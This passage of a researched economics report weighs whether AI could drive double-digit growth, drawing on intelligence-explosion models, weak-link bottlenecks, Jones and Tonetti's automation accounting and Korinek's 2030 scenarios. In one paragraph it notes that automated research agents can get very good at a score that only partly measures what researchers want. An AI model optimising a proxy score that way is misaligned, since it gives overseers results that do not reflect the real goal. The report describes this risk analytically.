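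Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and 49 percent of them produced an explosion. He cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The outcome depended mainly on how fast efficiency improved. None of the combinations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

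### Experiments need chips too

Tadepalli's calculation covers only the computing that runs AI researchers. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas, often by training new models. Ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips can't run ten times as many experiments.

A rough adjustment shows how much this could matter. Suppose staff and experimental computing each made up half of past research input, and the computing grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year. Then some of the past progress that Tadepalli credits to researchers came from the extra chips. If the stock of chips stops growing, automation also increases only the staff half of the input. Together these changes would cut the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.45, far too low for software improvements alone to produce explosive progress.

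The equal split is only an assumption. Tadepalli notes that estimates of how easily researchers can substitute for experimental computing vary from not at all to quite easily. Good AI researchers might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. Forethought cites a range of 0.5 to 2 for r after allowing for limited computing, which still allows either outcome.

In practice, the stock of chips will grow. In the wider feedback loops of the model by Davidson and colleagues, AI designs better chips and a richer economy buys more of them. But this means that the software-only explosion, the fastest kind, is also the least certain to happen, and an explosion that depends on chips would have to wait for factories and power stations to be built.

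### The tasks left to people

Benjamin Jones, who objected to the historical case for explosive growth, has also argued that research has its own bottlenecks. In a 2019 paper, he, Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones showed that tasks AI can't do may prevent explosive growth even when AI automates most of the work of producing ideas. Someone may still have to build the apparatus, recruit the patients or decide which result to believe, and research could go no faster than those steps, even if everything else were instant.

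How tight the limit is depends on how far more of one kind of research work can replace another. Suppose AI does its share of the tasks instantly and for free, and people move to the rest. A formula in Tadepalli gives the greatest possible speed-up:

greatest speed-up = (1 / share of tasks left to people)^(1 / (1 − σ))

σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If AI does 80 percent of the tasks and every project needs them in fixed proportions, σ is zero and research can go at most five times as fast. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 62 times. At 95 percent automation, the limits rise to 20 times and more than 2,000 times. So Jones's objection is very strong if research tasks can't substitute for each other at all, and much weaker if they can even moderately well. Tadepalli's value comes from a model of the whole economy, because nobody has a good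 measurement for research.

The limit also rises as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people, which is why his capability condition is met so easily. He assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes a skilled person, and he uses METR's tasks, which have clear goals. Choosing which experiment deserves a month of computing may take an experienced researcher only an hour and still be among the last things AI learns to do well. If people still have to do even 5 percent of research, progress speeds up for a while and then stops accelerating.

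### Why a related model finds almost no effect

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In their three scenarios, AI's effect on research makes the economy's stock of ideas only 0.07, 0.20 or 0.61 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers. He now works at the Anthropic Institute, which published *Economic Scenarios*, and did the research for the other paper at the University of Virginia.

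The numbers are small because research in the model gets the same share of GDP as it would without AI. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030, so research spending is too, and the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent in the final year instead of 1.67 percent. If the larger budget lasted, it would add about 10 percent to the stock of ideas, but that would take decades.

| Assumption | Davidson and colleagues | Korinek and colleagues |
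|---|---|---|
| What increases research effort | Better software, better chips and higher output | Higher GDP only |
| Whether research improves AI | Yes | No, the scenario fixes AI's progress in advance |
| Substitution between tasks | One in the main case | 0.5 |
| Diminishing returns | Separate for software, chips and other research | Steep for all ideas |
| Period | Open-ended | Up to 2030 |

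The second row matters most. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, 1 percent more research spending eventually adds only 0.35 percent to the stock of ideas, and none of those ideas makes AI better. With a return that low, the feedback loop dies out. They say that the model can't produce a research-driven explosion and that their figures are "likely a lower bound". Any gains from AI improving itself enter the model only through its assumptions about how capable AI becomes.

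The two results are therefore compatible. Korinek and colleagues give a good reason not to expect more research on medicines, materials and other fields to do much for growth by 2030, because even large increases in research take a long time to pay off. They have not tested whether AI research could make AI much better by then. If research brings double-digit growth soon, it will probably do so by making AI workers cheaper and more capable, with new medicines and materials following later.

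### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its software in May, up from a few percent in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they could without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

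Tests with a fixed goal gave the most striking results. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

A second experiment was closer to real research. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. It scored them on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves.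 But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. That last failure is typical of the risk in automated research that agents can get very good at a score that only partly measures what the researchers want.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. It preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had made a poor choice, this doesn't mean the models have better judgement than its researchers. The improvement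 over five months is more informative than either score, provided the judging model doesn't favour answers that resemble its own.

Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even without good judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People could set the direction, which is a small part of the work, and leave the rest to Claude. This is a reasonable case for a large speed-up, but the time people need for their part would limit it unless that part keeps shrinking.

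Anthropic has an interest in how people read these figures, since it sells Claude and needs investors to pay for more computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asks whether the report is marketing and stresses that faster development would take more computing. But Anthropic isn't alone in taking the prospect seriously. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that in December 2025 OpenAI called self-improving AI potentially dangerous if researchers don't share what they learn about it.

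The 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's October assessment of Anthropic is a rough guide to how much of the extra output becomes progress. It is much less than the fourfold gain in output that staff had reported in March, with weaker models. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or do extra work of little value because it has become easy. Limits on computing could also explain the gap, by restricting how fast the company can test ideas. If progress depended on staff output with a weight of 0.4 and on computing for the rest, four times the output would give 1.7 times the progress with computing unchanged.

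A speed-up of 1.7 is already large, but an intelligence explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing by itself. Anthropic's chips and staff were also growing quickly over the same period, so its record can't yet show whether the speed-up would keep growing without ever more spending. This should become clearer when spending on computing slows. If AI progress then slows too, AI's contribution to its own research is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion.

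## How tasks that stay scarce hold back growth

Faster AI research makes machines better at the tasks they can do, but any necessary tasks they still can't do limit what the whole economy can produce. Economists call such tasks weak links. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger. It broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in the cold, and better engines would not have prevented that.

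Computing is the best reason to take weak links seriously. Charles Jones points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. American growth stayed at about 2 percent as computing became much cheaper. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that anyone who had foreseen that fall in price in 1970 might well have expected an unrecognisable economy.

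### What it is worth to make a task free

A simple production function shows how strong the limit is. Suppose the economy needs many tasks, and X₁, X₂ and so on stand for how much of each it gets done. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output Y satisfies

1/Y = a₁/X₁ + a₂/X₂ + a₃/X₃ + …

where each a measures how important a task is.

Y is like the average speed of a journey with several legs, where each X is the speed on one leg and each a is that leg's length. Making one leg instant saves only the time that leg used to take. A task's share of total spending corresponds to a leg's share of the travel time. If tasks that take a share s of spending become free and unlimited, their terms drop out of the sum, leaving 1 − s of the old total, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

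For other elasticities σ below one, Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the factor (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They use σ = 0.3.

| Share of spending that becomes free | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software) | 0.9% more | 2% more | 6% more |
| 30% | 17% more | 43% more | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 35% more | 2 times | 8 times |
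| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, an infinite amount of free software would make the country about 2 percent richer. That is probably far too low as a forecast of what AI programmers will achieve, because the calculation covers only the tasks that software does now. Better software would also take over tasks that people do, which would raise s above 2 percent.

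To add 8 percentage points to annual growth for ten years, AI would have to raise output to 2.16 times what it would otherwise have been. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, AI would have to eliminate the cost of tasks that account for 54 percent of spending within the decade. That share is 83 percent if the elasticity is 0.3, and 23 percent if it is 0.75.

The formula leaves out what happens to the people who used to do the work. Jones and Tonetti consider an AI that does all the work a person could do remotely, which they suppose earns half of all wages, or a third of GDP. (Dingel and Neiman's estimate for jobs that people can do from home was close, at 46 percent of wages.) If this work became free and the workers stayed idle, output would rise by 50 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. If they all moved to other jobs and did them equally well, those jobs would have twice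 as much labour and total output would double. Spread over ten years, that is about 4 extra points of growth a year in the first case and 7 in the second. An AGI confined to a computer could therefore bring the country close to double-digit growth for a decade, but only if the people it replaced, such as accountants, quickly became competent at the remaining jobs, such as electrical work.

### Baumol's cost disease

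The same equation explains why an industry that keeps improving adds less and less to growth. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet took as many players and minutes to perform as in Schubert's day, while factories needed ever fewer workers to make a car. Musicians' pay still had to rise, or they would have left for other jobs, so concerts became more expensive compared with cars. Work that doesn't become more productive therefore takes up a growing share of spending, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

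Suppose two tasks each take half of spending. Machines do one and get 10 percent better every year, while people do the other and never improve. If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks is 0.5, output grows by almost 5 percent in the first year. After ten years the machines' task has become so cheap that it takes only 28 percent of spending, and growth is below 3 percent. After 30 years its share is 5 percent and growth is 0.5 percent, although the machines are still improving by 10 percent a year. Growth keeps slowing after that, and output never reaches twice its starting level.

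According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent as computing became far cheaper and more plentiful. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that the share would have kept rising.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has lasted at least 200 years. This view would explain why electricity, engines and computers did not raise the growth rate. Each made some tasks cheap, and the economy then depended more on the other tasks.

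People who do the tasks that stay scarce can benefit. Jones gives the example of radiologists, whose numbers and pay have risen even though software can read scans. Automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise its wages because the remaining quarter becomes more valuable, but automating that quarter too would lower them.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti have made the most ambitious attempt to measure how much weak links matter. They issued a newer version of their paper in November 2026, but the figures below are from the March draft, which carries a warning that the numbers may change.

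They start from the result that productivity does not rise at the moment a firm hands a task to a machine, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. To measure that gain, they needed to know which tasks machines did in each decade, and no official statistics record this.

They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. For each industry, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed decades ago. Then they asked what percentage of each task machines did in various years, and took the average. For American private business, the estimate was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining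 human tasks shifted to machines.

Jones and Tonetti combined these percentages with official data on output, workers and capital, and assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They calculated that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs, and that people probably hardly improved at all. For example, a graduate without a computer is unlikely to be much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950.

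They then imagined that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87 percent of the growth in TFP between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have done a third of the tasks at almost no cost, but people's slow progress at the other two thirds would have held back growth. Agriculture would have lost only 28 percent of its TFP growth, because capital earns a much larger share of income there and machines had a slightly smaller advantage over people.

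The 87 percent figure is much less certain than it looks. It falls to 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with 0.5. The latter would mean that productivity would have fallen without automation. The larger problem is the reliance on ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation happened. If the true speed was half its estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation contributed much. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times, but this will test only whether ChatGPT's estimates are consistent, not whether they are accurate.

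The estimates have also changed a lot. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at "around half". The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), from the same month, estimated machines' advantage at 5 points a year or more.

### Two simulations of the future

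In the second half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti model automation as self-reinforcing. Higher output funds more research, new ideas improve the machines, and better machines automate more tasks, including research.

In the slow version of the model, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without the acceleration. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve at the rate they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential task always needs a person.

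In the simulation where growth explodes in 2060, it reaches double digits almost twenty years earlier. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that a later version has growth of 13 percent by 2040. So this model doesn't show that weak links rule out double-digit growth within 15 years. However, the fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, which the United States has not matched since then except in the rebound from the pandemic. If machines throughout the economy started to improve that quickly only now, the whole path would shift about six years later, and growth would approach 10 percent around 2046.

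Jones and Tonetti also modeled a case in which machines can never do 3 percent of tasks. Growth then eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. In the slow version, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do those tasks. During those years, an economist could learn almost nothing from growth statistics about whether AI would one day be able to do everything.

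In his essay on AI, Jones writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links, and that this is likely to take decades. He now has a stake in the outcome. According to the essay's Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), he has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June, on leave from Stanford. The company approached him after he had finished the essay.

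### How fast machines would have to take over

Jones and Tonetti's accounting also gives a rough rule for the speed of automation that fast growth requires. When machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the tasks that remain, so each of those gets more labour. If capital and labour keep steady shares of income, then

growth from automation = share of remaining human tasks automated each year / (1 − σ)

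With their elasticity of 0.3 and the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent of remaining human tasks a year, this gives growth of 2.4 percent a year, close to the actual growth of American labour productivity. For growth of 10 percent, machines would have to automate 7 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, or 5 percent if the elasticity is 0.5. The whole economy, including hospitals and building sites, would therefore have to automate its work faster than computer manufacturing did, at 4.2 percent a year.

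People who expect AGI soon think it would automate work fast enough to overcome bottlenecks, because it could take over many kinds of work at once. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues support this view in theory, finding that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once human labour is no longer the scarce input. He predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, limited by things like energy.

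The argument holds if machines can do everything. That would require robots that match people at general physical work, which the post predicts around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring renovated buildings and helping confused dementia patients at night for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that this difference in forecasts explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth.

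### Whether substitution gets easier with time

Another reply is that weak links exist, but people find ways around them. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, describes how a newly installed router at one radio facility in Arkansas stopped flights across the United States. Nothing could replace the router for a few hours, but engineers could install a spare within a month, and within twenty years they could redesign the network so that no single router mattered.

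Neely also cites a calculation by Jones and Tonetti in which output falls by 68 percent if tasks worth 1 percent of GDP suddenly become ten times less productive. That result assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, the loss is only 8 percent. An elasticity as low as 0.2 is reasonable for a sudden breakdown, but much less so for a change over several decades.

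The evidence on how easily one task can substitute for another is indirect. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, including an average of 0.3 from a large review and values between 0.4 and 0.7 from recent papers. They treat these as upper limits for substitution between tasks, because the estimates also capture the effect of firms automating more of their work. The underlying studies mostly describe an economy in which inputs changed by modest amounts, and nobody has observed what happens when a third of all work becomes free.

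An elasticity that rises with time would help growth over fifty years. It gives much less support to the claim that double-digit growth will arrive in 10 to 15 years, because many of the workarounds would take at least that long. People would have to work out how to redesign hospitals around robots and cities around cheap transport, and then rebuild them.

### Why the two camps talk past each other

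In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) suggests that models like Jones and Tonetti's are unlikely to change the minds of people who work on AI. The models contain nothing specific to AI, and a growth economist would have recognised every part ten years ago. Their numbers come from decades of data, so the last few years of AI progress barely affect them. An optimist who thinks those few years changed everything has no reason to accept the forecast.

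Coey proposes several changes to the model. It could separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so that AI could improve itself. It could include digital workers that multiply as companies invest in them. It could also let researchers focus on bottlenecks, rather than assuming that new ideas improve every task in the same way. This last change seems the most important, because a bottleneck task becomes more expensive as everything else gets cheaper, so the reward for automating it keeps growing.

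But the rewards for automating nursing, teaching and construction have long been enormous, and inventors have still made little progress. Optimists therefore have to argue that AI will supply the missing ability, which again depends on what AI and robots will be able to do. Coey admits that it is far easier to suggest extensions than to build them, and quotes the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model.

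Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups remain far apart even when they have an incentive to agree, and suggests that their starting beliefs may be the reason. The rule for the speed of automation turns those beliefs into rates that people can check. An economist who starts from the historical record expects machines to take over about 2 percent of the remaining human work each year. An optimist's forecast requires 5 to 7 percent a year for as long as the fast growth lasts.

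### Work that people may always want from people

Some tasks might remain weak links even if machines could do them perfectly well. People value a concert or a waiter's friendliness partly because it comes from a person. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects workers to move into a "relational sector" of such services while machines take over other work, much as 40 percent of the American workforce once moved from farms to factories and offices.

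Music is an encouraging example for human workers. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* reports that musicians panicked when films with recorded sound appeared in 1927, and a Music Defense League spent hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music". After 130 years of recordings, live music is still widespread, and demand for it extends well beyond star performers.

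The economist Philip Trammell shows how far this could go in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one, so this person cares much more about machine-made goods. Yet people get tired of having more of the same. With one unit of human services and five of machine-made goods, human services take 52 percent of spending. With ten units of machine-made goods, they take 99 percent.

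Trammell doubts that this will happen, mainly because machines will also create new kinds of products. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly all their money on songs. But people invented cars and smartphones, and the whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector is now only 1.1 percent of American GDP. Similarly, Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth as competitors kept introducing other drinks.

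Another reason is that a person can attend only one event at a time, so a human performance has to compete with whatever machines can offer that evening. Trammell thinks rich people who prefer driverless taxis would not take a ride with a human driver even if it were free.

His essay is about whether workers will keep their share of income, which is a slightly different question from growth. Some things he expects to compete with labour for people's money, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, are just as scarce as labour. If spending shifted to them, workers would lose out and growth would still slow. The argument about new goods does support faster growth, since machines could invent and produce them.

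Care is a harder case than music because it is a much larger part of the economy. Trammell names haircuts, nursing and teaching as the main exceptions to the rule that people eventually find substitutes for whatever is scarce. They have been exceptions so far because no machine has had human hands and a human mind. If robots had both, the only reason left would be that some people want a human carer. Many patients would want one at the bedside, but few mind who does the billing, mixes the drugs or changes the sheets.

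Growth could be fast for a decade even if some tasks never improve. Suppose that services worth a quarter of today's spending never improve and everything else becomes free. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, output could still quadruple, which is enough for about 15 percent growth a year for ten years. If it is 0.3, output would rise by 81 percent, or about 6 percent a year over the same period.

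### Land, legal responsibility and physical work

Land is the clearest example of something machines can't make more of, but farmers have found ways to grow far more food on each acre. Trammell notes that mining, which also depends on fixed natural resources, is only 1.2 percent of American GDP. If land took 5 percent of spending and everything else became free, output could rise 20-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, or 3.6-fold with 0.3. A shortage of land could eventually stop growth, but probably not in the next 15 years.

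Laws could reserve some tasks for people even if AI could do them. *What will remain for people to do* calls these "moral limits", meaning tasks where it matters ethically that a person does them. Sentencing a criminal is an obvious candidate. How much such rules slow growth depends on how much work the responsible person must do. A doctor who signs a hundred AI-written prescriptions an hour hardly limits output, but one who must check each prescription properly can be as much of a bottleneck as before. Governments can also change these rules, and would face pressure to do so if they became very expensive.

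The same paper gives comparative advantage as another reason to expect people to keep working. Even if machines were better at everything, it would still make sense for people to do the tasks at which their disadvantage is smallest. Those jobs would not be weak links, though, because machines could also do them whenever more of the work was needed. Full employment would therefore be little evidence that human labour was still holding back growth.

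Physical work is probably the weak link that matters most for the next 10 to 15 years. It is a very large one, because if remote work earns half of all wages, work that must be done in person earns the other half. It need not be permanent, since a robot could in principle wire a house. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 robot race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, even though driving is a single task with huge investment and a very large market. General-purpose robots may take less time because one system could learn many jobs, but companies would still have to build millions of them.

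## Estimates built from tasks and adoption

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on growth estimate how much of today's work AI will make cheaper, and by how much, and then add up the savings. To add them up, they use Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If one activity gets slightly cheaper, the whole economy's total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the percentage saving times that activity's share of spending. For example, if bookkeeping takes 2 percent of a country's spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2 percent.

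For AI, the rule becomes:

gain in TFP ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI affects × adoption × saving per task

Adoption is the share of the affected work that people actually do with AI. Korinek and colleagues give an example in which workers earn 60 percent of national income, AI affects 30 percent of their tasks, firms use it for 40 percent of that work, and each use saves 0.45:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

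TFP would be about 3 percent higher than without AI. The 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to a 36 percent fall in costs. Because the inputs multiply, one low input keeps the whole gain small. For example, if firms used AI for only a tenth of the affected work, the gain would be less than 1 percent.

### One formula, answers ten times apart

The best-known estimate of this kind, in Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), puts the gain in total factor productivity at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs side by side.

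| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share, adjusted for which industries AI affects | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel chose the higher value for every input. No input differs by more than a factor of three, but together the differences multiply to a factor of about ten. Even so, they estimate only 0.7 percentage points of additional growth each year.

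Other estimates also fall well short of double-digit growth. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to American TFP growth. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) builds on Acemoglu's framework and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. It projects that AI will make GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035. Acemoglu's own figure for GDP is a rise of 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

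All of these estimates are based largely on AI's abilities in 2023 or 2024, though the OECD's higher figures allow for some improvement. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a 2023 study in which researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere rated which job tasks language models could speed up, and Penn Wharton used the same ratings. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a 2024 study of where computer vision would be worth its cost.

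Those inputs are now badly out of date. Since 2023, the best models' time horizon has grown from minutes to about a working week, and the same performance costs far less. By late 2025, people were already using Anthropic's Claude enough to affect 14 percent of all work tasks by Korinek and colleagues' measure, which counts assistance at half weight. A ceiling of 20 percent for the whole decade therefore looks too low. The savings may be larger too. Field trials suggest that AI cuts the cost of a task by 26 to 36 percent, but an Anthropic estimate based on conversations with Claude implies about 80 percent.

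But better inputs would not make the formula suitable for AGI. If AI did all human work at no cost, Acemoglu's version with Aghion and Bunel's labour share would give a TFP gain of 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year for a decade. Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes, and replacing every worker would be a large one. The formula also covers only savings on existing tasks, so a new medicine discovered by AI would add nothing to the estimate. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it.

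### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues start from the same formula but let AI improve. Their model divides American workers into two groups. AI directly affects only the 62 percent in "cognitive" occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs. It affects the rest, such as builders and cooks, indirectly. The table gives the inputs for three scenarios, with logarithms converted to percentages.

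| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost where people use AI | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work it does without a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |

In the modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of the work that people did before. In the extreme one, it does 30 percent, which amounts to nearly half of all cognitive work. The results are for the start of 2030, and the growth rates cover the previous twelve months.

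| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| TFP above that path | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above that path | – | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
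| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the three scenarios and say that nobody can yet rule out any of them. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so ordinary growth this year and next would not be evidence against the extreme one.

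In that scenario, cognitive workers would earn less than they would have without AI, even though the country would be much richer. Total labour income would be almost the same as without AI, because workers would get a smaller share of a larger economy, and owners of capital would receive the whole gain. To make up cognitive workers' lost income, the government would have to transfer about 9 percent of GDP to them, close to what it now spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

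The extreme scenario also requires AI to do a lot without robots. In that scenario, AI affects tasks that earn half of all wages by 2030. Dingel and Neiman estimate that the jobs people can do entirely from home earn 46 percent of wages. The model's cognitive group includes nurses and schoolteachers, who do much of their work in person. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web version of the model for general readers, says that the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

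### Why GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP

In the extreme scenario, TFP rises by 13.4 percent and GDP by 32.4 percent. Most of the difference comes from extra capital. When a firm hands a task to AI, the money it used to pay a worker goes to chips, data centres and software. This raises the yearly return on capital from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, so people invest more. By 2030 the country has 56 percent more capital than it would have without AI.

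Growth accounting gives the approximate size of each effect. Higher TFP raises GDP by 13 percent and the extra capital raises it by about 24 percent, while higher unemployment lowers it by 4 or 5 percent. Multiplied together, these effects come close to the model's total. An estimate that counts only TFP, as the basic formula does, therefore misses more than half of the growth when AI replaces workers on a large scale.

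The result depends on how readily investors supply the capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that they supply 3 percent more for each 1 percent rise in its return. If they supplied only 1 percent more, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent above the path without AI. If they supplied unlimited capital at today's rate of return, it would be 43 percent above. Korinek and colleagues admit that their assumption implies more investment than five years of normal saving would supply, but argue that AI runs on computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. This argument is reasonable for chips but more doubtful for the power stations that supply their electricity.

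Growth of 15.4 percent would also be temporary. If AI eventually did all cognitive work at the extreme scenario's cost savings, and everyone it displaced found another job, the model's equations imply that GDP would be about 2.35 times as high as without AI. GDP would already be 1.32 times as high in 2030, and at that year's pace the rest of the gain would arrive in a little over four years. After that, growth would fall back unless AI kept getting cheaper or robots began to take over physical work.

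### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because their model leaves out robots. Capable robots would raise growth by extending automation to the 38 percent of workers whom the model treats as out of AI's reach. Strong feedback from research, which the model also leaves out, would raise growth further.

Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It has no recessions, financial crises or catastrophes. Laid-off workers in the model don't cut their spending in a way that causes further layoffs, which matters when unemployment reaches 12 percent. A software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, although finding the job takes time.

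Anthropic published some of outside economists' criticisms of a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Some also doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

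### How long adoption takes

Between the modest and extreme scenarios, adoption triples, while the share of tasks AI affects and the saving per task each rise by a slightly smaller factor. Adoption is also the input that AI companies control least. If adoption reached only 20 percent in the extreme scenario and nothing else changed, the model would give growth of about 6 percent in 2030 instead of 15.4 percent, even if every displaced worker found a new job immediately.

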